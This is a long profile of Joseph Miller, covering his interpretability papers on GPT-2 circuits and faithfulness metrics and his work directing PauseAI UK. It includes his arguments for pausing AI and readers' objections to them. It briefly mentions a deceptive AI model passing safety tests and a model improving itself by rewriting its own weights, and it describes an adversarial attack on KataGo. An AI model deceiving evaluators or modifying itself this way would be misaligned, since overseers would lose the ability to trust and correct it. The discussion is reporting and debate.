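# Joseph Miller: from interpretability research to directing PauseAI UK

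## Who is Joseph Miller, and how did his career run?

Joseph Miller is an AI safety researcher and campaigner in Britain. He directs PauseAI UK, the British chapter of an international movement that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. He came to campaigning from technical work. He was a research engineer at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and then a fellow of MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Most of his papers are in a field called mechanistic interpretability.

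Miller's research and activism overlapped. He joined a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, the year before his best-known paper came out, and he was still publishing research when he became director of PauseAI UK.

### Mechanistic interpretability and PauseAI

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a trained neural network. Their work is necessary because nobody writes the rules a language model follows. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good enough, and nobody can understand the finished numbers just by reading them. In an essay for Elon University in North Carolina, Miller (2026) told general readers that the behaviours of these systems are not designed: "They're discovered later, often by accident, often too late."

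Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually pick one narrow task, such as finishing the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and look for the part of the network that produces "Mary", which they call a circuit. To check it, they replace or remove activity in the network, which is called ablation, and see how the answer changes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how far such checks can be trusted. Interpretability appeals to people working on AI safety because someone who could read a model's workings would not have to judge it by its behaviour alone. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, including Miller, hoped for "greater assurance over AI system behavior" but thought that the field's methods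 first needed conceptual and practical improvement.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he worried that AI might destroy humanity. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later it coordinated protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. It demands a pause in the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, until developers can prove the technology safe and keep it under democratic control.

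In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the chapter's work posted on 5 June 2026, Miller (2026) described what this would involve. A new international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, which would give bargaining power to countries that feared exclusion from its benefits. Miller thinks governments could enforce the agreement because the supply chain for AI chips is so centralised. He leaves drafting treaty texts to other organisations.

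PauseAI Global, the international organisation, starts national chapters, gives them their first funding and coordinates them. Its website names organisers in twelve countries besides the UK, including Canada and Kenya, and lists Miller as part of the leadership team. The site also lists PauseAI US, but Miller describes it as fully independent, with only informal ties to the other chapters. The federation is recent. PauseAI UK was a division of PauseAI Global until shortly before June 2026, so Miller was not running a separate organisation for at least the first part of his tenure.

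### FAR.AI and MATS

Miller's earliest traceable AI safety paper dates from January 2023. He was one of several researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere who showed that an attacker could trick KataGo, a superhuman Go program, into serious blunders. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists the paper under that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper was about robustness, meaning whether a system holds up against an adversary, and his interpretability work came later.

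His dates of employment at FAR.AI are unclear. He gave it as his affiliation in July 2024, on the faithfulness paper with Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, who both listed themselves as independent researchers. An affiliation on a paper often reflects where someone did the work, so he may have left before the paper came out.

By October 2024 he was affiliated with MATS, which then stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. The programme pairs people entering the field with experienced mentors. A cohort spends twelve weeks in Berkeley, California, and selected scholars can continue for another six to twelve months in London. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lists Miller as one of four core contributors and thanks MATS for bringing the team together. The paper's method controls which part of a network learns from which data, so that a developer can later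 delete an unwanted ability.

MATS's page for the paper by Cloud and colleagues lists Miller and the other three core contributors as fellows but doesn't give their cohort. The paper's date makes a 2024 cohort likely. Alexander Matt Turner, the paper's senior author, is by far the most likely to have been Miller's mentor. Turner led a MATS group called Team Shard in late 2023, and MATS's *Team Shard* page still lists him as a mentor, now alongside Alex Cloud, another of the paper's core contributors. Turner had also joined Google DeepMind by November 2023. If Turner was the mentor, Miller received some of his research training from an employee of the company he had protested against the year before.

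Miller was still affiliated with MATS in January 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues released their review. A London extension would explain this, though MATS does not mention one for him.

His last known research paper first appeared in June 2025. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for methods that alter a model's input text to activate chosen features inside the model. The paper later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. The conference date makes his research career look longer than the evidence supports, since a version of the paper was public by the time he turned to organising more or less full time.

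Author databases mix his papers with those of other people named Joseph Miller, so an accurate count of his publications requires checking each paper's co-authors and subject. One automated list includes at least twelve papers since 2014 under a single Joseph Miller, including one on dust-resistant connectors for optical fibres.

### From a two-man protest to director

PauseAI's first London protest, outside Google DeepMind's office near King's Cross, had two participants, Miller and another campaigner, Alistair Stewart. "The first ever protest was organised by Alistair. I showed up," Miller told the local reporter Tom Foot three years later (*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, Foot 2026). The month is a little uncertain because Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, dated the group's first protest to May of that year, which could mean the London demonstration or the one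 in Brussels.

By October 2023 Miller was helping PauseAI recruit. That month he co-wrote a post about one of its protests, as the movement prepared to gather in Parliament Square on 21 October to call for a global moratorium before the first international AI safety summit. He had therefore publicly supported a pause nine months before he published the faithfulness paper, which interpretability researchers know him for.

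The date Miller became director has to be inferred, because William Baird held the title before him. The host of The Human Podcast introduced Baird as the UK Director of PauseAI in an interview released on 11 December 2024, *Why I Dropped Everything To Try Pause AI Development*. Baird had managed a farm in New Zealand before moving to Britain, where he met MPs and helped to organise protests, including one outside the summit at Bletchley Park.

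Miller was also an organiser, whatever his title. On *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (2023), his page of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he advertised the February 2025 protests in London, New York, Stockholm and other cities. He later blamed himself for the weak London turnout, explaining in a comment on *One Year of PauseAI UK* that he had been busy around that time and had "put far less work into organising it than other protests". This implies that he had been organising London protests before February 2025. In April he announced PauseCon, the movement's first conference, which was held in London that June.

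"About one year ago, I started spending most of my time organising PauseAI UK," Miller wrote in the June 2026 review, adding that at that point he "largely ran the UK chapter by myself". But he had help from the wider organisation. The Islington Tribune, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, credited another campaigner, Ella Hughes, with organising that summer's demonstration at Google DeepMind.

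By August 2025 the press was calling Miller the director. He therefore took over from Baird, or from whoever followed Baird, between mid-December 2024 and August 2025, and early summer 2025 fits his own account best. An undated PauseAI vacancy notice for a UK director weakly supports this timing. It offered a twelve-month contract at €45,000 to €60,000, reporting to PauseAI's Global Organizing Director, and the duties included help with "future UK-based PauseCon events". PauseAI probably wrote this after it had begun planning a PauseCon, and the reporting line fits a date before the chapters became separate organizations. The notice does not show that Miller got the job.

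His role since then is not in doubt. PauseAI (2026), in its press release on the London march of 28 February 2026, and the AI policy newsletter Transformer, in its report *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, both quoted him as director. By June he had a deputy director, Matilda da Rui. He was still director in September, when he spoke to Foot at a protest outside Downing Street.

### Oxford and his education

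In November 2025 Miller opened a university branch, PauseAI Oxford. He organised, hosted and spoke at its launch on 13 November in the bar of Reuben College. The launch, open only to university members, began with a talk listed on the university's events site as *Why AI Will Cause Human Extinction* (2025), followed by drinks. Two weeks later he held a second meeting in the same bar, titled *How to Pause AI Development* (2025). He planned the *PauseAI Oxford* series as a mixture of talks, training sessions and actions in support of a global pause.

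These listings are the main evidence about his education, but they are hard to reconcile with the other evidence. His entry for both meetings was "Reuben College, Director of PauseAI UK", and his general affiliation on the site was ["University of Oxford, PauseAI"]. Yet according to the profile Elon University printed above his essay, he "will enter" Oxford's PhD programme in autumn 2026, almost a year after those meetings.

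Both could be right. Reuben is a graduate college, so Miller may have been taking a master's degree there before a doctorate, or had some other connection with it. The profile may also have the wrong year. Its dating is loose in at least one other place, since the essay is dated January 2026 but mentions an AI model that came out in early February. The master's degree seems the simplest explanation, but this is a guess.

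Neither Oxford's listings nor the Elon profile gives Miller's subject, his supervisor or any earlier degree. It is unknown where he took his first degree or what he studied. In the essay he calls himself a "former engineer", which fits his job at FAR.AI but could refer to something earlier.

It is also unclear whether he began the doctorate in autumn 2026. Miller was still campaigning that November, using his Effective Altruism Forum profile to urge London's AI safety researchers to join PauseAI UK's March Against AI Extinction on the 21st. No successor as director had emerged by early December.

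## What did his research on neural networks find?

Miller's interpretability research consists mainly of two projects. In 2023 he and Clement Neo found a single neuron that helps a language model choose "an" over "a". In 2024 he, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that a standard test of circuits gives very different scores depending on small details of the experiment. Both projects mostly used GPT-2, a 2019 model. Later researchers have corrected or extended parts of each.

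A language model like GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs read from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to output it next.

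A circuit is the part of a network that researchers think carries out one task. They test it by ablating the rest of the network and measuring faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model's behaviour. In activation patching, one kind of ablation, researchers replace the activity of the ablated parts with activity from a run on a different prompt.

### The "an" neuron

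Miller and Neo began their study at a 48-hour hackathon, which they won. *We Discovered An Neuron*, which Neo posted as clementneo, describes the puzzle behind the study. GPT-2 predicts one token at a time, but the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. To write "an apple", the model has to favour "an" before it has produced "apple".

Getting GPT-2 to output "an" was surprisingly hard. Miller and Neo gave up on the smallest version and moved to GPT-2 Large, which gave "an" a 64% probability after "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". They had to put a sentence about picking a pear before this, because otherwise the model was more likely to continue with words like "up". Changing "apple" to "lemon" made "a" the top prediction.

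The two prompts differ by one word, so any difference in the model's activity must come from that word. Miller and Neo ran the lemon prompt repeatedly, each time copying in one layer's activity from the apple run, and measured how much of the original logit gap between "an" and "a" this restored. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0's MLP matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so they concentrated on layer 31.

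Neurons in the same MLP do not affect one another, so the pair could patch them one by one. Copying in neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the gap, while copying in the whole MLP recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing useful on this prompt.

One prompt is weak evidence about what a neuron does in general, so they also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more active neuron 892 was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activity levels "an" was always the top prediction. But "an" was GPT-2 Large's top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times in the text.

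The neuron's weights suggest how it works. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its output weights, to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. Every token also has a list of numbers, its embedding. GPT-2 calculates a token's logit by taking the dot product of the final residual stream and the token's embedding, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Neuron 892's output weights have a higher dot product with the embedding of "an" than with that of any other token, so its activity directly raises the logit for "an".

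Miller and Neo called this match "congruence" and used it to look for other neurons that predict a specific token. They first looked for tokens that matched one neuron much better than any other. One neuron they found this way matched "though" but also predicted "however". They then required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match. In the five strongest pairs, the neuron's activity correlated strongly with predictions of its token.

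Neuron 892 promotes "an" after earlier layers have registered that a vowel is likely to follow. Miller and Neo did not trace how those layers do this, so they did not solve the puzzle they had started with. When a reader asked what feeds into the neuron, they described a brief check in which no single layer stood out. They also warned that congruence might not measure a neuron's real influence, since other neurons or attention heads could predict the same token and later layers could cancel the effect.

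One reader also asked whether Miller and Neo had tried many similar tasks and reported the one that worked. They replied that it was the first thing they had investigated. Another reader pointed out that the size of a neuron's output weights can mislead, because a neuron with small output weights could have just as much effect if its input weights were large. Miller and Neo partly accepted this and suggested a score that would account for the input weights.

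Hanna and Ameisen (2026) got much closer to an answer in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using newer models from the Qwen-3 family. They gave the models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Inside the 14-billion-parameter model, they found features that represent "accountant" before the model outputs the article. These features activate others that promote "an". Switching off the planned word's features made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them fivefold where a model had failed greatly improved its choices.

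The smallest models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always produced "a". GPT-2 Large has about 0.8 billion, so it is unsurprising that it tends not to output "an". Neuron 892 probably corresponds to the last step in the process Hanna and Ameisen describe, since it promotes "an" and has no particular connection to apples.

### How reliable are faithfulness scores?

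The 2024 paper is about the methods that interpretability researchers use to check each other's circuits. Chughtai had previously studied how small networks learn mathematical operations, and Saunders had co-written OpenAI research that used one language model to explain another's neurons. Together, Miller and colleagues identified six choices that a researcher makes in every ablation experiment:

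| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Divide the model into layers, attention heads, neurons or smaller features |
| Component | Overwrite a node (the whole output of a head or MLP), an edge (the connection between two nodes) or a full path from input to output |
| Value | Insert zeros (zero ablation), random noise, an average over many prompts (mean ablation) or values from another prompt (resample ablation) |
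| Token positions | Ablate at every position in the prompt, or only at some |
| Direction | Start with a normal prompt and destroy the signal, or start with an altered prompt and restore it |
| Set | Ablate the circuit, or everything outside it |

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Their main example was the best-known circuit in a language model, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had published in 2023. It is the part of GPT-2 that is supposed to supply "Mary" at the end of the sentence about John buying flowers, a task called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues scored it with this formula:

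faithfulness = 100% × (F_correct − F_incorrect) ÷ (M_correct − M_incorrect)

M_correct and M_incorrect are the full model's logits for the right and wrong names. F_correct and F_incorrect are the same logits after the researcher has ablated everything outside the circuit. If the full model's logit for "Mary" is 3 points higher than its logit for "John", and the gap is 2.61 points with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 87%, the score that Wang and colleagues published. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name.

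Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes, using averages over prompts with three unrelated names. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the typical score rose to nearly 150%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, but their node ablations left some extra connections in place, so they had tested a larger circuit than the one they described. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

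Scores were also consistently higher when the recipient's name came second, as in "John and Mary", than when it came first.

Scores also rose with the number of prompts in the average. Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87% figure. They suspected that an average over so few prompts is noisy enough to push the model towards particular wrong names. The original study used around seven prompts per sentence template, possibly by accident, since its released code appears to split the requested number of prompts between the templates.

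Even the order of the calculations changed the faithfulness score. If the full model's logit gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging the gaps first gives a faithfulness of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged the gaps first, and the other method gave substantially higher scores on their circuit.

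Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

They found similar problems in two other circuits. One, in a tiny four-layer model, fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers had tested it with resample ablation on nodes and reported that it was right 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. With edge ablation, the score depended heavily on whether the replacement values came from one prompt or from an average. The score also dropped when the test kept the circuit's edges only at the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions.

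The other circuit recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer. The circuit's discoverers had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, and Miller and colleagues accepted that their result did not refute that work.

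These results could just mean that some ablations are better than others. To test this, Miller and colleagues used toy transformers whose weights implement a known program, so that the right circuit should be obvious. One toy model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

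Earlier researchers defined the correct circuits using zero ablation, then tested three automatic search methods that relied on resampling. The methods seemed to perform poorly. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the circuits and to search for them, and adapted all three methods to work on edges, every method recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

They concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if a researcher wants the indirect-object circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation is better if the researcher only wants to know how the model picks the right name. Niels and Iván, two scholars in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, made a similar point using a toy circuit whose output never changes, which looks essential under zero ablation but irrelevant under resampling.

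One reader of Miller and his colleagues' online summary objected that there is a correct ablation once a researcher asks a clear enough question. Miller and his colleagues agreed and said they had meant the same. Another reader noted that averaging over ordinary web text would work much like zero ablation, so the term "mean ablation" is vague until the researcher specifies the prompts. The team conceded that their wording had been imprecise.

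Miller and colleagues also released AutoCircuit, a Python library for finding and testing circuits. On a two-layer model, it ran a popular search algorithm much faster than the official code did, and its running time did not depend on the number of edges in the circuit.

### What later research has confirmed and corrected

Later work has supported the central finding. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and tested whether the more faithful one was also better at reproducing the full model's answers on new prompts. Across four search methods, the more faithful circuit was worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In comparisons between the published indirect-object circuit and altered versions of it, the rate was 4.4% with resample ablation and 33.9% with mean ablation.

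Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the ablation itself, which feeds the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. Restoring some of the full model's original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked wrongly. But they also used resampling to decide which circuit was better, so their results cannot show which ablation researchers should use.

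The distinction between nodes and edges matters even more than the 2024 paper suggested. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections, instead of only those in the circuit, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the indirect-object test, however, edge ablation gave the higher score, so researchers cannot assume that the same method will always score a circuit higher.

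Some ablation results are robust, though. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used three kinds of ablation on a model doing off-by-one addition, and all three gave the same result.

The paper's warning about individual prompts needs correcting. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced the extreme scores to the formula, which divides by the margin by which the full model scores the right answer above the wrong one. On some prompts that margin is close to zero, so a small error becomes a large percentage. Without the division, the errors on those prompts tended to be smaller than on others. Wu and colleagues called this variation "largely benign". They studied circuits found by an algorithm, so their results don't directly show that the variation in the hand-built circuit from 2023 is benign, but their explanation fits its most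 extreme outliers well.

Wu and colleagues also reported that models seemed to use different circuits for the same task when the wording changed. In one grammar task, the circuits for two groups of sentence templates had almost no connections in common. If so, there may be no single indirect-object circuit to find, which would be a more serious problem for the whole approach. However, Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task and found that circuits with different connections could carry out the same computation, so a lack of overlap alone does not prove that a model is using a different mechanism. The two results are compatible, because Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were and kept the wording pattern fixed.

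Researchers have partly replaced the 2023 formula. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, cited the 2024 paper when they fixed the replacement prompts for every task. Their version of faithfulness subtracts the score of a model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) ÷ (full model − fully ablated model)

In the earlier example, the full model's gap was 3 and the circuit's was 2.61. If the fully ablated model still had a gap of 1, the circuit's score would fall from 87% to about 80%, because the score would no longer include the preference that remains without the circuit.

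Mueller and colleagues then calculate faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and report two measures. One is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The other measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so a circuit that scores 150% is penalised as much as one that scores 50%. The organisers of a 2025 research competition used both measures (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The new formula can still be unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a case where resampling the test prompts could shift a score by roughly 122 percentage points, compared with a median of 5.6.

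Some researchers now vary the ablation as a routine check. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does so and cites Miller and colleagues to explain why. AutoCircuit has held up less well. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe it as limited to a fixed set of tasks on models of about GPT-2's size. They were introducing a rival library, but it does support much larger models and runs several checks instead of relying on one score. They also credit the 2024 paper with showing that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods, which is more than its experiments showed.

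No one has yet found a test that settles whether a circuit is faithful. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained to have unusually simple circuits, but reports that these circuits do not perform well under a stricter test called causal scrubbing. A replication of the method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that completed a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, which suggests that the search can assemble a mechanism the original model never used.

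### Papers with larger teams

Miller also co-wrote the KataGo paper with ten others. Its attack won more than 97% of its games against the program at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well by normal standards. ML Anthology lists Miller as a co-author of a 2022 workshop version, so his AI safety research dates back to at least 2022. The method in *Gradient Routing* blocks selected training updates. Miller's co-authors on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* included Chughtai and Saunders, and he was the fifth of six authors on *ContextBench*.

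## Why did he take up protest, and how have his arguments fared?

Miller was arguing for restraint in AI before PauseAI existed. In early 2023 he wrote a post titled *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*. Anthropic, an AI company, opened its Claude chatbot to the public that March. Miller asked in a comment what a public release was for, since he thought it would only intensify the race between AI companies. If Anthropic just wanted to fund safety research, he thought this was worth saying openly. In another comment, probably about the same post, he said he disliked what he had written and had deleted most of it, but felt that "someone needs to say it".

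Miller was unimpressed by the argument that one company's restraint makes no difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, had said in an interview that others would develop the same models without him. Miller replied that only four or five companies were in the race, so a chief executive who wanted to minimise the risk of extinction would at least try to arrange a joint slowdown before dismissing it as hopeless.

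In October 2023 he co-wrote *The International PauseAI Protest: Activism under uncertainty* with Meindertsma and Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US. The subtitle suits his own position, since his best-known essay argues from small probabilities and does not confidently predict disaster.

By March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, Miller wanted the company to call for governments to enforce a worldwide pause, seek a slowdown with its rivals and warn the public that AI might soon automate all office jobs. He also wanted it to explain how politics would work in a world with superintelligence, and what would persuade it that an AI system deserved moral consideration. He accepted that it might be important for Anthropic to stay in the race, and said it could do all of this while continuing to compete. But he argued that if AI is very hard to make safe, a conscientious company's systems are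 as likely to kill everyone as anyone else's, and competition forces it into almost the same decisions.

### The argument of "Why I'm doing PauseAI"

Miller published *Why I'm doing PauseAI* in April 2024, on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. PauseAI was about to hold protests in eight cities.

The essay begins with GPT-5, the OpenAI model that he believed was just entering training. He thought it very unlikely to end the world, but more likely to kill him than an asteroid, a supervolcano, a plane crash or a brain tumour. He argued that developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a new model will predict text, but little else about it. The gap between GPT-4 and superhuman ability might be small. Or GPT-5 might be so good at interpretability that it could improve itself by rewriting its own weights. When a reader found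 this last scenario odd, Miller explained that he was imagining OpenAI deliberately giving the model access to its weights, and agreed that the model would more likely speed up ordinary research. Safety tests might catch a dangerous model before release, but a deceptive one might pass them, and it might already be too late once training had finished.

He then argued that few people working on AI policy were trying to prevent the creation of GPT-6, and that few alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, expected robust solutions before its training began. He concluded that the world needed a backup plan and proposed mass protest.

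He thought protest was easier to start than technical research, which needs new ideas, or policy work, which needs other people's permission. He also thought AI was an easy target because protesters want to ban a technology that doesn't exist yet, while climate campaigners want to rebuild the energy system. He wrote that most people already supported a pause and almost nobody outside business and government cared deeply about building future systems. A pause might mean the public gives up large benefits, but few people get upset about missing benefits they have never had.

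ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had suddenly made people notice AI, and alignment researchers had been unprepared. Miller expected another such moment when people realised that AI was about to take their jobs. He argued that because people react late to exponential change, a small movement had to exist beforehand so that a large one could grow from it. He told researchers who thought protest was a poor use of their skills that the main skill it required was a willingness to do something weird. So few people attended, he argued, that one more person coming for a couple of hours every few months would make a large difference.

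Miller's model was the American sugar lobby. He quoted a politician who made one rude joke to a sugar lobbyist and then spent five weeks taking calls from constituents and mayors. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because those callers believed the politician was threatening their jobs, while an AI protester in 2024 was worried about a disaster that might never happen. By his own account, the people with the strongest motivation were on the other side. The sugar lobby is a better guide to what might happen once AI threatens many people's livelihoods, which is the moment he wanted to prepare for.

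He withdrew one of his supporting claims about OpenAI, and a reader challenged another. He had written that the company told the British government it would not let it test GPT-5 before the model's public release, which he took as evidence of how little OpenAI feared regulation. On 17 May 2024 he struck the claim out and added that it was "probably false". He had also written that the number of safety researchers at OpenAI was "dropping rapidly", and a reader pointed out that his links covered only two departures. Miller admitted to slight hyperbole but counted five departures in under six months. By the middle of May, Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's main alignment team, had left and the company had disbanded the team. The reader then agreed that numbers were falling, though probably not by half.

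### Did disappointment with interpretability drive him to campaign?

Miller first protested more than a year before he published his finding, in July 2024, that a standard test of circuits is unreliable, so a loss of faith in interpretability probably doesn't explain why he turned to protest. He might have become disillusioned while doing the research, but he doesn't mention any such disappointment in this essay, which came out three months before the finding. His only reference to interpretability there is a scenario in which GPT-5 is dangerously good at it.

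In the essay, Miller was pessimistic about the speed of technical work. He thought alignment researchers would probably run out of time, which is compatible with thinking their work is valuable. He also presented protest as something a researcher could fit around a job, as he did himself. He was still co-writing interpretability papers in 2025.

Miller later comes closest to expressing disappointment in his 2026 essay for Elon University, where he calls making AI systems reliable "a hard, unsolved scientific problem" and adds that many researchers think it is getting harder. But he is writing about AI safety as a whole, and in the same essay he praises the research of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Disappointment is therefore a poor explanation of why he began campaigning. It may have contributed to his decision to spend most of his time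 campaigning from mid-2025, but he doesn't give that reason in either essay.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The first challenge to *Why I'm doing PauseAI* came from a commenter named Matthew, who asked how low the risk would have to be for Miller to accept more AI development. Miller answered that, given the benefits, he would accept a chance of extinction of about 1 in 10,000 for each new GPT model. He estimated GPT-5's risk at roughly that level, so he would have been content for OpenAI to release it and then stop.

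Another commenter found this wild and worked out what it meant for people alive today:

1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000 people = 800,000 expected deaths

The sum is right, but a third commenter replied that any decision on this scale involves a huge number of expected deaths either way. The figure is only useful when compared with the deaths that AI might prevent. Miller had begun that comparison by citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century. Ord put AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. On those figures, a model that reduced the pandemic risk by 0.3% would offset a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. Miller said he would accept a higher risk if someone had a concrete plan for using AI in this way, but he expected AI progress to increase the risks from pandemics and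 other man-made threats before it reduced them.

One commenter rejected Ord's figures and put the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. If that is closer to the truth, AI has much less extinction risk to offset, and Miller's threshold looks too generous. The same commenter raised the expected deaths to 67.6 million by assuming that AI disasters would follow the same statistical pattern as war deaths. That figure is implausible because the calculation implies that every model release would kill at least 25 million people.

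Miller's threshold also fits poorly with his ethics. He described his preferences as vaguely total utilitarian, meaning he wants as much wellbeing as possible across all present and future lives. He reasoned that humanity could last for "zillions of years", so a small reduction in extinction risk would outweigh almost any gains from AI over the next thousand years. On that view, a long delay sacrifices very little, and even a risk of 1 in 10,000 seems too high if waiting would lower it. His enthusiasm for curing ageing, which he thought was worth some risk, makes more sense if people alive now count for more than future people.

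Matthew would have supported a pause if the chance of doom exceeded about one in three, a threshold more than 3,000 times as high as Miller's. But he stressed that the decision should depend on how much a pause would reduce the risk, rather than on the absolute level of risk, and he thought a pause would be more valuable later, once AI was advancing very quickly. Miller needs to answer this, because a large risk from GPT-6 justifies stopping only if the world would use the extra time to make it safer.

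Other readers disagreed about the risk from GPT-5. One put it at around 1%, a hundred times Miller's estimate. Another doubted that either of Miller's scenarios would happen and thought it important that the danger was still several years away. Miller doubted them too, but said he was "not 1 in 10,000 confident", and that the important question for his argument was whether GPT-6 would pose an unacceptable risk. He did not estimate that risk.

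### Could anyone control a mass movement?

One supporter tried to reassure readers that they could back PauseAI now and stop later if circumstances changed. A commenter called Rudolf replied that some support is hard to take back, because political movements have inertia and changes in culture rarely reverse. Miller agreed, and wrote that one of the main points of his essay was that by supporting PauseAI you "may unleash a force which you cannot control tomorrow". Rudolf saw this as a reason for caution, but Miller evidently saw it as a reason to take protest seriously.

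Rudolf's larger worry was that mass movements reason badly, because activism favours skilled activists, whereas careful argument tends to favour whoever is right. Environmentalists had straightforward science and a necessary cause, yet spent enormous effort opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Rudolf was unsure whether they had done more good than harm. Nuclear strategy, by contrast, owed a lot to sober analysts at places like the RAND Corporation, an American think tank.

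Miller called this "probably the best argument against PauseAI". He mainly replied that Rudolf was comparing protest with an imaginary safe alternative, when the default path was riskier than protest. He offered his own list of successes, including the abolitionists, the suffragettes, the American civil rights movement and the campaign against the American XL Bully, a dog breed that Britain had recently banned. He also said that good arguments often have no effect without political pressure. Experts had warned about pandemics long before Covid, and he thought an emotional mass movement for pandemic preparedness, even one with shaky reasoning, would probably have helped.

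The pandemic example is his best, because most of the movements he listed fought political oppression, and Rudolf had already accepted that protest works well there. They disagreed about whether AI is a simple enough problem for a crowd. Miller thought it was, because people only need to understand that "creating something smarter than yourself is dangerous" and the policy is in PauseAI's name. The slogan is that simple, but the international agreement he now supports is far more complicated, and a crowd that demands it wouldn't be much help in designing it.

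Miller and Matthew also disagreed about who should join protests. Matthew had attended a protest against Meta and was still unsure whether that had been a good decision. He wanted protesters to focus on catastrophic risks and not complain much about jobs or copyright. Miller answered that someone with those standards "implicitly only want[s] to attend small protests". He argued that most people worry more about their jobs than about extinction, so insisting on pure motives would make recruitment ten times harder. He himself raised the danger that a large movement that misunderstands the problem may eventually push for the wrong thing. He thought a pause was a broad enough goal to avoid this, but said he was quite uncertain.

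A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI Global has since reported evidence against the recruitment argument. The campaigner had expected people to join over other issues and start worrying about extinction later, as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to care about animals. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up, and media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The campaigner now thinks PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does. This is only one person's account of a few attempts, and it concerns recruiting individuals, not marching beside an organisation that has its own members.

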